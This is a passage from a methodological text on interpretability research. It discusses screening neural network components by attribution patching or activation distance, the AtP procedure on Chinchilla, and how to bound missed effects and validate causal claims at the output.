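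A distance that ranks effects imperfectly can still be useful for screening, or choosing which components to test properly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed such a procedure for attribution patching in *AtP*. For a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, far too many to patch one at a time. They therefore rank the components by attribution patching's quick estimate, then patch the top-ranked ones to measure their actual effect on the output. They judge a screening method by how many runs it takes to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects.

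If screening ranks a component too high, one unnecessary patching run reveals the mistake, but a component ranked too low never reaches the shortlist, so the error goes unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues look for these misses by patching random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper confidence limit on the largest effect they might have missed, provided that the effects of different components roughly add up. Backup heads and other interactions can violate that assumption.

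A simpler check is to patch a random sample of the rejected components individually. If none of 300 has an effect above the chosen threshold, the researcher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected components do. But with 100,000 rejected components, that could still leave almost 1,000 important ones. Schultzberg recommends random checks for products too, because a company that stops measuring outcomes whenever the proxy looks good can't notice if the proxy stops working.

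Screening by distance is worthwhile only if it saves enough computation to justify the effects it misses. The savings can be large, as in the pruning comparison, where cosine took minutes and output measures took hours. The fair comparison is often with attribution patching, which also takes little computation and ranked the effects of Picozzi's feature removals very accurately. Researchers should prefer a distance only if it achieves better recall for the same computation, or similar recall for less.

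If a study bases a causal claim only on distance, it has no later step that would catch an error. Suppose patching a head moves a later activation a long way, and a study concludes that the head determines which name the model chooses. If that movement has no effect on the choice of name, the false positive becomes the study's conclusion instead of just requiring one extra run. Passing the validation tests would make the claim more plausible, but those tests measure how well distance works on average, and this head could be an exception. Such a claim usually concerns only a few components, so measuring their effects at the output takes little compute.
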